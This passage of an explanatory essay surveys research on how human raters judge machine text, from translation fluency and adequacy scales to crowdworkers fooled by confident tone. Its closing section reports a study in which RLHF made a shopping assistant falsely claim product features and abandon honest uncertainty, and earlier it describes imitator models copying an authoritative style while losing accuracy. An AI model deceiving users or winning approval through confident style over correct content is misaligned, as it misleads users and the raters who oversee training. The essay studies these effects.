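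Raters can look things up, of course, but each check costs time. The weight-guessing results allow a rough estimate of how many raters would have to catch an error before a firm tone stopped paying. Without feedback, confidence raised an adviser's credibility by 0.34 points. With free feedback, it lowered the credibility of an adviser who was wrong by 0.59. If a share c of listeners discover the error, the average gain from sounding confident while wrong is

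(1 − c) × 0.34 − c × 0.59

which stays positive until c reaches about 37%. Participants who had a confident adviser and had to pay for feedback bought it for only about 13% of the photographs. The estimate is crude, since guessing a stranger's weight is not much like reading a chatbot's answer. In the group that could buy feedback, confidence also had no reliable effect on credibility ratings, although participants still moved their own estimates further towards the confident advisers.

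Pairwise voting gives voters a clue that a single adviser can't. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a careful voter may stop to check. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. When two witnesses disagreed about the car accident, people believed the confident one until they learned of the mistakes.

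## Fluent translations that get the meaning wrong

A translation can be checked against its source text, so someone who reads both languages can judge its *adequacy*, meaning how much of the source's meaning it preserves, separately from how well it reads. Scoring accuracy separately is harder for most chatbot answers because they have no source text to check against.

### Two scales that moved together

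The fluency and adequacy scales come from American evaluation campaigns. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that reviewed machine translation for the US government, proposed rating translations for intelligibility and fidelity (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021, *Experts, Errors, and Context*). In the 1990s a programme at ARPA, the defence research agency, rated them for adequacy, fluency and comprehension. The Linguistic Data Consortium later wrote two five-point scales for contests run by NIST, the US standards institute. Fluency ran from 1, "Incomprehensible", to 5, "Flawless English". The adequacy score depended on whether none, little, much, most or all of the meaning came through.

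The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), now a conference with a yearly contest, adopted fluency and adequacy scores in 2006. A year later Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, examined how well the scales worked. More than 100 people spent 330 hours judging translations between English and four other European languages. Two judges who scored the same translation gave it the same fluency score 40% of the time, when random scoring on five points would produce 20%. The usual measure of agreement corrects for chance:

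kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For fluency that gives 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25, and for adequacy about 0.23. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that judges had no instructions on how to quantify meaning, or on how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next.

Systems that scored higher on fluency also tended to score higher on adequacy. Callison-Burch and colleagues ranked the competing systems by their average score on each. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 for translation into English and from 0.71 to 0.96 for translation out of English. They concluded that people seemed to have a hard time separating the two qualities, and that the distinction might be false.

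The correlations don't prove that, because each one compares average scores for only five to eight systems, and a system with better training data may produce translations that are both more fluent and more accurate. The systems of 2007 also tended to get grammar and meaning wrong together. One turned a German question about the occupation of Iraq into a sentence that began "Can the US their occupation sustained if it to the Iraqi people not food". A judge could reasonably give that low scores for both fluency and meaning.

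WMT switched from scoring translations to ranking them against each other in 2008, because judges had been quicker at ranking and had agreed more. When it returned to scores in 2017, it kept adequacy and dropped fluency, partly because research the year before had again found the two scores to be highly correlated. Dropping fluency is harmless if the scores are correlated because systems that write more fluently also preserve more of the meaning. But if smooth prose makes raters think more of the meaning has survived, the adequacy score partly measures fluency. Translations that are fluent but wrong would show which explanation is right, and by 2017 a new kind of system was producing them.

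### What neural systems changed

Statistical systems, the standard before neural networks, assembled translations from short phrases they had matched in existing translations. A neural system chooses each word based on the whole input and everything it has written so far. Its output is therefore usually a coherent sentence, even when it gets the meaning of the source wrong.

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural and statistical translation systems trained on the same data. After training on 386 million words of English with Spanish translations, the neural system scored 31.1 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, and a basic statistical system scored 28.4. With little data, the neural system did far worse than the statistical one and made very different mistakes. When trained on 1/1,024 of the text, it translated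 "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish meaning "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". When trained on 1/64 of the text, it got the sentence nearly right but wrote "Syrian" in place of "Republican".

Unfamiliar kinds of text also led to fluent mistranslations. Koehn and Knowles trained each of their German–English systems on one type of text and tested it on the others. Given "Schaue um dich herum" (look around you) from a set of subtitles, the neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." The statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless but too obviously wrong to mislead a reader.

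Neural systems also left out more of the source text. In a comparison of two German–English systems with equal BLEU scores, the neural one dropped an estimated 5.9% of source words (3,769 of 64,379) and the statistical one 3.5% (2,274). An omission is hard to spot when the remaining words still form a good sentence.

In the same comparison, both systems translated a clause containing a verb that had not occurred in the training data. The German "die Polizei ihn einkesselte" means that the police closed in on him. The statistical system left the verb untranslated and produced "police einkesselte him", while the neural system produced the fluent but wrong "police stabbed him".

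Suppose a bilingual judge scores both on the five-point scales. She might give the statistical version 2 for fluency and 3 for adequacy, since the reader at least learns that the police did something to him. She might give the neural version 5 for fluency and 2 for adequacy, because it has the right people but the wrong act. The false sentence would then total 7 points and the other 5. A reader without German would probably prefer the false sentence by a wider margin, since she can't judge adequacy.

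Fluency was still a fair guide to quality on average. The neural system correctly translated about 60% of unseen words, against 53% for the statistical one. Translations that read well but got the meaning wrong were rare even in 2016. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) counted 434 among the 43,911 segments submitted to WMT that year, or about 1%. Readers who trust fluent output will therefore usually be right, but they will have no warning when the translation is wrong.

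### Trust after a misleading translation

Most people who use machine translation to read foreign news can't check it against the source. They can judge its fluency at once, but will learn that the meaning is wrong only if something later reveals it. Martindale and Carpuat mention a case from October 2017, when Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them".

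To see how such errors affect trust, they showed American adults five translations of news passages, supposedly all from one system. Participants read each translation and rated their trust in it and in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same good translations except in fourth place, where 29 participants saw a good one, 32 a clumsy one, and 28 a fluent but misleading one. Participants answered a comprehension question before seeing the human version, and the answers confirmed that the last group had been misled.

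The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The misleading one lowered it by only 0.21, which was not reliably different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Trust in the misleading translation itself did not fall after participants read the human version, going from 3.00 to 3.11, a difference well within chance. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most, because earlier research on face recognition had found that people lose more trust in a machine after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

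This was a pilot study with one example of each error, and other differences complicate the comparison. The clumsy passage was also fairly low in adequacy, and so hard to follow that half of the otherwise careful readers got its comprehension question wrong. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a sensible response to a text that was hard to understand. The groups also differed beforehand, as 57% of those who saw the misleading passage already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of those who saw the clumsy one.

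It is unclear whether the misled participants noticed the errors. They had to compare two passages to see that they disagreed, and nobody asked them afterwards whether they had noticed. In the weight-guessing experiments of Sah and colleagues, feedback destroyed trust in confident advisers who were wrong, but the error was a plain difference between two numbers. If many of the misled participants missed the disagreement, showing readers the right answer may not be enough to expose a fluent mistake.

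### How professionals and crowdworkers ranked the same translations

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, because bilingual crowdworkers' scores for its output did not differ significantly from their scores for professional translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers had tested older, weaker systems, and that raters who see sentences in isolation can't catch errors that only the surrounding text reveals.

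Freitag and colleagues tested the point on a much larger scale. They took ten translations each of the English–German and Chinese–English news texts from WMT's 2020 contest. Human translators produced five of the twenty, including a German version, Human-P, for which linguists paraphrased an existing translation as freely as they could. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored all twenty on a scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of six professionals for each language pair marked errors using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework.

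Under MQM the rater gives no overall score. She highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and calls it major, minor or neutral. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, the penalties are

major error = 5, minor error = 1, minor punctuation error = 0.1, neutral = 0

and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25, the maximum. A low score is good. "Police stabbed him" contains a single error, but if the rater calls it major it costs as much as five awkward phrases. She also has to compare the translation with its source to find it, which a general impression of quality doesn't require.

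The table gives the rank of each human translation under each method, with the best machine for comparison. The original WMT raters scored only nine of the Chinese–English translations.

| | WMT 2020 raters | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
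| English–German, best machine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chinese–English, Human-A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, Human-B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, best machine | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whether they marked errors (MQM) or scored on a 0–6 scale. Crowdworkers using the same 0–6 scale ranked a machine first for Chinese–English, and their scores barely separated the candidates, with averages from 4.83 to 5.11. Since professionals ranked the humans higher even on that scale, much of the difference must come from who was rating. Error marking was more precise and showed a larger gap between humans and machines.

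The WMT column needs more caution. Its Chinese–English raters were crowdworkers who compared each translation with a human reference in English and never saw the Chinese, so they may have marked Human-B down for wording that differed from the reference. Its English–German raters were researchers and translators, yet they ranked Human-P last.

The error categories show that the crowd was mainly missing mistakes in meaning. In the Chinese–English data, machine translations averaged 5.33 penalty points per segment and human translations 3.53. Accuracy errors account for 72% of that gap and fluency errors for about 3%. The machine translations were nearly as well written as the human ones but got the meaning wrong more often, so a rater who went by the quality of the English would have seen almost no difference. For English–German, accuracy errors made up 66% of the gap and fluency errors 11%.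 These shares depend partly on the fivefold weight for major errors, but the professionals rated 69% of accuracy errors in Chinese–English as major, against 11% of fluency errors.

Fluency doesn't fully explain the crowdworkers' ratings, however. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easy to compare with the source, and that this is why Human-P did badly. Literalness is also a surface cue, but a different one from fluency. Among the English–German machine translation systems, WMT's raters placed Tohoku, which had the best accuracy, third, and eTranslation, which had the best fluency, ninth.

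The professionals using MQM ranked Tohoku ahead of eTranslation on accuracy but behind it on fluency. This also bears on the question from 2007, since it shows that skilled raters who have to mark individual errors can tell the two qualities apart.

### Marking errors first, then scoring

MQM needs trained experts, who can cost twice as much as ordinary translators, and annotating a segment can cost up to ten times as much as giving it a plain score. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper protocol, ESA. The annotator highlights every problem in the translation and labels it major, for example a changed meaning, or minor, for example a slip in grammar or style. A special tag covers omissions, which leave nothing to highlight. The annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view.

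The order of the steps matters because the annotator looks for faults before settling on an impression. In a test on English–German output from WMT 2023, a new round of MQM and a round of ESA each put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's independent MQM annotation. ESA took 34 seconds per paragraph, and MQM took 49. Scores given without marking errors matched WMT's order less well and put the human translation in the second group of systems, while MQM put it clearly first. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that plain scoring is more sensitive to fluency and style, which made up 60% of the errors in the human translation. They assume that the human translation was the best.

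Error marking is still far from exact. Kocmi and colleagues hired MQM annotators who found 0.53 errors per segment in translations where WMT's annotators had found 3.37. When the same annotators repeated the task two months later, they marked an overlapping error only about 30% of the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement, which varied with the protocol, the language pair and the type of text. For some tasks, language models agreed with human annotators as well as the humans agreed with each other.

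### Large language models in the contest

Professional translators used ESA on the nearly 50,000 translations in WMT's 2024 campaign, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). By then large language models had joined the specialised translation systems. The organisers, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here but ...". In 2025 the campaign moved to harder source texts and whole documents, and Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled that year's findings "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

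Neither campaign's ESA scores can show whether language models still write better than they translate, because ESA records how serious an error is but not what kind it is. Counting only major errors would miss most mistranslations, since professionals rated just 27% of them as major in Freitag and colleagues' English–German data. The 2025 campaign used MQM for two language pairs, and only those annotations separate accuracy from fluency. For the other pairs, someone would have to classify the marked errors by type, which Kocmi and Zouhar's team regard as a task for diagnosis rather than ranking.

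The 2020 finding that machines trailed human translators mainly on accuracy therefore applies to the specialised neural systems of that year. Language models may have narrowed the accuracy gap, or they may have closed the fluency gap first, making the remaining mistakes even harder to see.

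## Crowdworkers who judge form instead of content

Unlike the crowdworkers who rated translations, people who rate a story, a recipe or a piece of advice have no source text to check it against, so they must choose what to look at. Three studies from 2021 and 2023 examined what crowdworkers notice and miss in text from models released between 2019 and 2023, all far weaker than today's.

### Guessing who wrote it

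Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk crowdworkers to tell human writing from machine writing. Each read five passages of about 100 words, which were stories beginning "Once upon a time", local news articles or recipes. People wrote some of the passages, and either GPT-2 or GPT-3, OpenAI models from 2019 and 2020, wrote the rest. Workers rated each passage on a four-step scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", then gave a reason or suggested a change that would make the text seem more human.

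Workers correctly judged whether a human or a machine wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when it was GPT-3. In the GPT-3 groups, they rated about two-thirds of the passages as human-written, though only half were, and they chose "definitely" for about half of their answers.

Clark and colleagues then sorted the reasons given in 150 explanations from the GPT-3 groups. Form (format, style and tone) accounted for 47% of the reasons, and the meaning of the text for 25%. The rest were beliefs about what machines can write. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 explanations, often to support opposite conclusions. One worker thought a missing Oxford comma suggested a human author, because "A computer would know better," while another thought perfect punctuation did.

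Workers may have formed an impression first and found a reason afterwards, so their explanations are imperfect evidence of what swayed them. They were also guessing whether a person or a machine wrote each text, which is a different task from judging how good it is. Bad grammar was not a good sign of machine authorship, because GPT-3 rarely wrote ungrammatically.

Clark and colleagues also tried training 1,170 new workers to judge the GPT-3 texts. One group read advice to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style, and its accuracy was 52%. A second group practised on three texts, seeing the right answer and an explanation after each, and reached 55%. The third practised on three pairs, each with one human and one machine text, and reached 53%. Only the second group's improvement was statistically reliable.

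That practice did change what workers looked at. In 150 explanations from workers who had received it, 50% of the reasons concerned content, double the earlier share, and the share concerning form fell from 47% to 33%. Three examples were evidently enough to draw workers' attention to content but not to teach them which faults to look for.

### Stories with and without a comparison

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked raters about quality instead of authorship. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a forum user, and had a version of GPT-2 write another story for each prompt. No story was longer than 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers scored the human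 stories and, a week later, the GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second batch.

The table gives average scores for the human stories and then the GPT-2 stories. The human scores in the first column are ranges because three groups of workers rated those stories on different days.

| | Workers, one story at a time | Workers, both stories together | Teachers, one story at a time |
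|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 3.82 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| Coherence | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 4.38 / 3.73 |
| Relevance | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.82 / 2.54 |
| Likability | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 | 3.48 / 2.99 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

All the raters thought GPT-2's grammar was about as good as the human writers'. But its stories soon wandered from the prompt, and the teachers scored them much lower on relevance. Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time gave GPT-2's stories and the human ones similar scores on all four qualities. Karpinska and colleagues repeated the teacher ratings with three certified teachers from the freelance platform Upwork, who also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar.

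Workers who saw the human and AI stories together did notice the difference. Karpinska and colleagues think that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous, and that seeing a human story alongside gives them a standard. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two.

This supports pairwise voting, as on Arena. But anyone who reads a story and its prompt can see when the story ignores the prompt. A false statement in a well-organised answer is harder to spot, and crowdworkers in the next study missed such errors even with a better answer beside them.

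### Small models that copied ChatGPT's style

In early 2023 several groups trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitators from models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. For 255 prompts, 71 Mechanical Turk workers compared an imitator's answer with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and for about 70% of the prompts the majority rated the best imitator's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

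The 13-billion-parameter model was much less accurate than ChatGPT on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31, while the model scored 20 before it trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterwards. A model about half its size fell from 17 to 10 after the same training.

Training changed the style of the answers far more than their accuracy. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%. ChatGPT, given the same prompts a second time, wrote a list again in 83% of cases. GPT-4 judged 57% of answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the imitator wrote an introductory paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

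Some of the approval was deserved, because the untrained models often failed to follow instructions and the imitators stayed on task. Gudibande and colleagues measured accuracy on separate tests, so the 70% figure does not show how many of the answers that workers approved were false. But a developer who looked only at the workers' votes would not have known that the model's factual knowledge had declined.

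In terms of the first section's formula for cue bias, imitation brought c, the difference in surface cues, close to zero, so a rater who didn't check the facts had little basis for choosing between the answers. If workers had fully registered d, the difference in quality, ChatGPT should have won most of the comparisons. The close result suggests that they missed much of d, which is a different failing from preferring style to accuracy.

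### Why a first impression goes unchecked

Checking content takes more effort than noticing style, which can explain all three results. Grammar, layout and tone quickly create an impression of quality, and nothing in these tasks made raters test it by rereading the prompt, comparing paragraphs or looking up a fact. This affects judgments of some qualities more than others. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites research in which crowdworkers found it very hard to judge whether a text was useful or repeated itself.

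Crowdworkers paid per task earn less per hour if they check each text carefully. Karpinska and colleagues paid 20 cents a story. At the teachers' average pace of about 70 seconds per human-written story, that comes to roughly $10 an hour. One worker's median time was 13 seconds, which works out to about $55 an hour.

### Low pay and inattention

Perhaps the results only show that underpaid workers skim, and are weak evidence of how people judge text. There is good evidence for part of this. On average, 42% of the ratings Karpinska and colleagues collected came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. On the day with the worst data, removing those workers raised the average coherence score for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Accepting only workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 completed tasks barely reduced the share of hasty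 ratings.

The problem persists. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that only 24% of participants passed an attention check designed to be easy, although the researchers had screened them beforehand, offered a bonus for passing and spent almost £800 on the crowdsourced ratings.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. Workers who saw two stories together earned 35 cents for the pair, less per story than those who saw one, yet only they noticed that GPT-2's stories were worse. Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge their imitators, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd's, even though it had no pay incentive to rush.

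A newer version of Clark's experiment provides better evidence. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers $2 an article, or about $15 to $30 an hour, to say whether a person or GPT-4o had written it. People had written half of the 60 articles. The readers had to explain each decision in a paragraph, so they couldn't just click through. Four of them, who didn't use chatbots for writing, labeled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but also just over half of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

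Five other readers, who regularly used chatbots for writing, identified 93% of the model's articles and rarely mistook a human's article for a machine's. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300, across rounds that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. They received no training or feedback. The less experienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. The experienced ones also relied heavily on vocabulary, but they knew which words chatbots overuse and that people make more grammatical mistakes than chatbots do. Surface cues can therefore work well for readers who know what they indicate, at least for guessing authorship.

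The groups were tiny, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five experienced readers because they resembled one who had done very well. Still, the inexperienced readers did about as badly as Clark's crowdworkers, despite better pay and a task that made them read. This suggests they lacked knowledge more than effort. A similar gap appears in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), where crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The researchers suggest this was because the crowdworkers lacked the experts' training. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers on the Prolific platform rated chatbot answers and agreed only weakly with one another. The researchers reviewed cases where the workers disagreed with an AI judge and tended to side with the AI, perhaps because the workers knew too little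 about the subject or spent too little time on it.

### Academics who liked dense answers

Raters who know a subject and care about the result can also rely on appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat to 23 prompts in three rounds. All three were academics on the research team at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. They scored answers from 1 to 5 in the first two rounds and reported errors in the third, where the prompts asked about things that didn't exist.

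The evaluators tended to value dense answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. One complained that an answer was too brief to be fully justified, although the two colleagues who analysed the ratings considered it clear and complete. Another prompt asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education that the team had made up. Gemini correctly replied that the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this.

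The crowdworkers also had trouble keeping the rating criteria apart. They confused correctness with depth, for instance, or relevance with consistency, and their scores seemed to reflect their overall impression of the answer. This resembles the halo effect in the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected.

Three evaluators from one institution are too few to show how common these patterns are. Oliveira and colleagues inferred the patterns from scores and comments. They did not compare answers that differed only in their number of references, so they could not measure how much references alone swayed the scores. A copying error also spoiled the citations in the first round, so the evidence on references comes from later rounds. Both the evaluators and the analysts said the workload was overwhelming, so fatigue may have had the same effect here as low pay has on Mechanical Turk. The study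 is valuable mainly because it used chatbots from 2025 and raters who were unlikely to rush through the task for money.

The results for GPT-2 and the ChatGPT imitators are a poor guide to how crowds would rate current models. Readers could see faults in GPT-2's stories by comparing them with the prompt, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of that kind. Their remaining mistakes are more likely to take knowledge or checking to notice, and crowdworkers were worst at catching those.

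Clear instructions may help crowdworkers judge content instead of form. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), people rated healthcare chatbots' answers in small paid tasks, using a detailed rubric and examples of good and vague explanations. They penalised missing information and factual errors, even subtle ones, more strongly than the language models that judged the same answers. But the project did not compare them with people who had no rubric, so it is unclear how much the rubric contributed.

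## Assertive and complex wording in rated answers

A firm tone can keep raters from finding errors even when they have a list of errors to look for, which should draw their attention to content. Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers such a list, told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and varied the tone of the answers. The workers came from the platform Prolific, spoke English as their first language and had perfect approval records. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so low pay is a weaker explanation for missed errors here than it was on Mechanical Turk.

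### What lowers an overall score

The first experiment measured how much each kind of error counts against a text. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four chatbots of 2023 wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written texts from the same datasets. Hosking and colleagues combined one group's quality scores with another group's marks for ten kinds of error and fitted the formula

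score = b − (w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + … + w₁₀ × e₁₀)

where each e is 1 if workers marked that kind of error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points the error costs. They used Lasso regression, which looks for the weights that best predict the scores but charges a small penalty for the size of each weight, so that weak ones drop to zero.

Six of the ten kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusing to answer lowered ratings by far the most. Factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less. Inconsistency means misreporting information from the prompt, as when a summary changes a figure in the article. The four kinds with no weight were also the rarest. Leaving out each kind of error in turn barely changed the other weights, but the weights are based on few examples. The published error rates imply only about 17 refusals and 54 texts with a marked factual error.

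Factual errors may get a low weight because raters notice them and forgive them, or because raters miss them. Suppose a factual error lowers a rater's score by a full point when the rater spots it, but only one rater in four does. The average score then falls by only 0.25, and the regression makes factual errors look like a minor fault. A refusal gets its full penalty because every rater sees it. The regression can't separate the two causes, but the second experiment suggests that missed errors explain much of the low weight.

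Looking for errors also changed the overall scores. The scores of workers who marked errors first followed those errors more closely than the scores of workers who had never seen the list.

### The answer to a different question

In the attention check described in the first section, Hosking and colleagues paired a normal answer with a "distractor", an answer to a different prompt. Workers rated the distractor lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction.

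Workers are unlikely to have misunderstood the question about facts, because the instructions covered this case with an example in which a response with correct but irrelevant information should lose marks for relevance but still pass on factuality.

Workers did not mark distractors down for repetition, refusal or formatting, which are easier to judge. The bad impression therefore seems to have affected mainly their ratings of the qualities that were hardest to check. A halo effect would produce this pattern if raters rely on their overall impression when they lack direct evidence.

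### Four hidden instructions

To test whether a confident tone can hide errors, Hosking and colleagues placed a short instruction, hidden from the workers, before each prompt. Two of the instructions asked the model to change its tone, either to sound cautious and unsure of the topic or to sound authoritative and persuasive. The other two asked it to change its wording, either to short, simple words, as if for a child, or to long words and technical terms. A baseline had no instruction. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, produced 1,500 answers this way.

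Separate groups of workers marked errors, scored quality, and rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The instructions might change how many mistakes the models actually made, so Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, in which workers and authors found an error.

| Instruction | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: workers | Inconsistency: authors |
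|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Technical | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Workers missed most factual errors under every instruction except the cautious one, and they missed the most in authoritative answers. By the authors' count, authoritative answers had roughly twice as many factual errors as cautious ones, but workers marked only about a third as many. A developer who had only the workers' marks would wrongly conclude that an authoritative tone reduces factual errors.

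Workers also missed repetition in authoritative answers, though it takes no expertise to spot. Hosking and colleagues found it in 10.5% of these answers, while the workers found it in 1.2%. So lack of expertise can't fully explain why workers missed errors in confident text. They may have read it less critically. The link with tone also held when the researchers grouped answers by how assertive raters found them instead of by the instructions used to generate them.

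Limited time probably mattered too. Workers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, which pays for less than three minutes of work at £13 an hour. In that time they had to read both answers, check each for seven kinds of error and give each an overall score.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics, and rated incorrect answers nearly as accurate as correct ones. Correct answers averaged 3.77 for accuracy and incorrect answers 3.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correct answer would be rated higher than an incorrect one only about 55% of the time.

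### How well the experiment isolates tone

The instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. In one example from Hosking and colleagues, a model was asked for a sloe gin recipe. It gave one when told to be authoritative, but when told to be cautious, it replied that it knew little about sloe gin and explained how distillers make ordinary gin. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

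The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and Hosking and colleagues removed them because raters found them hard to judge. If the models refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious answers would contain fewer mistakes because they dealt with easier requests. Putting the refusals back in did not change the conclusions much.

The authors' sample is also small, with 300 answers, or 60 per instruction, before removing refusals. The published percentages fit counts of 6 wrong answers out of 48 for the cautious instruction, 12 out of 59 for the baseline and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative one. Differences this small could easily be chance, so it is uncertain whether an authoritative instruction makes models less accurate. The gap between workers and authors is harder to attribute to chance. At the workers' rate, the 57 authoritative answers would contain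 about one factual error, but the authors found 14.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo knew their hypothesis when they checked the answers for errors, and they could see each answer's tone. They may have searched confident answers more thoroughly, which would exaggerate the effect of tone. If confidence instead made them miss errors, as it did the workers, they would have understated the effect. Independent experts who did not know the hypothesis would have been a better standard. A stricter idea of what counts as an error would explain why the authors found more errors than the workers in every kind of answer, but it would not so easily explain why the gap was four times as wide for authoritative answers as for cautious ones.

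The answers in this experiment differed in quality, so d in the formula for cue bias was not zero. The experiment therefore supports the claim that assertive wording makes raters miss errors, but it does not isolate how many points assertiveness adds to a rating when the content stays the same.

### Long words and firm words in quality scores

Workers gave authoritative and technical answers slightly higher quality scores than the baseline and gave cautious answers the lowest. Across all answers, quality correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53). Part of the link with assertiveness may come from the form, which labelled the scale "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the response was. A rater who thinks an answer is good will probably find it persuasive, even if its tone is mild. Raters also found simple answers less assertive, so the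 two ratings moved together and neither correlation with quality isolates the effect of one trait.

Technical wording did not affect error marks the way firm wording did. Workers found factual errors in 4.4% of technical answers and 5.1% of simple ones, a difference well within chance. The authors also found errors in fewer technical answers (18.6%) than simple ones (25.0%), a difference of only about four answers. Raters who take technical language as a sign of knowledge may therefore be partly right.

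The quality scores seem to conflict with Oppenheimer's finding that using long words needlessly makes an author look less intelligent. But his readers judged the writer, while these workers judged how useful an answer was. The models also wrote as experts would, and a technical term in a how-to guide may convey information that a simpler word would lose. Complexity did mislead workers about repetition. They noticed it in 3.2% of technical answers, no more than in the baseline, while the authors found it in 15.2%.

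### Does RLHF make models more assertive?

Hosking and colleagues looked for signs of this by plotting each model's average quality score against its average assertiveness. At the same quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning.

This is weak evidence because the two models came from different companies, differed in size, training data and probably much else, and had both learned from human preferences. Hosking and colleagues, two of whom worked at Cohere, call the result preliminary and recommend a comparison that starts from equivalent base models. The plot better supports the more modest claim that answers can score well without sounding so sure, since Command's did.

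In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The model acted as a shopping assistant for users who wanted a product with a certain feature. Its information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out or did not mention it. Another language model then classified the assistant's statements as positive, negative or uncertain.

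When information about a product feature was missing, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. Honest expressions of uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that RLHF had mostly preserved its ability to identify the facts but changed what it told users.

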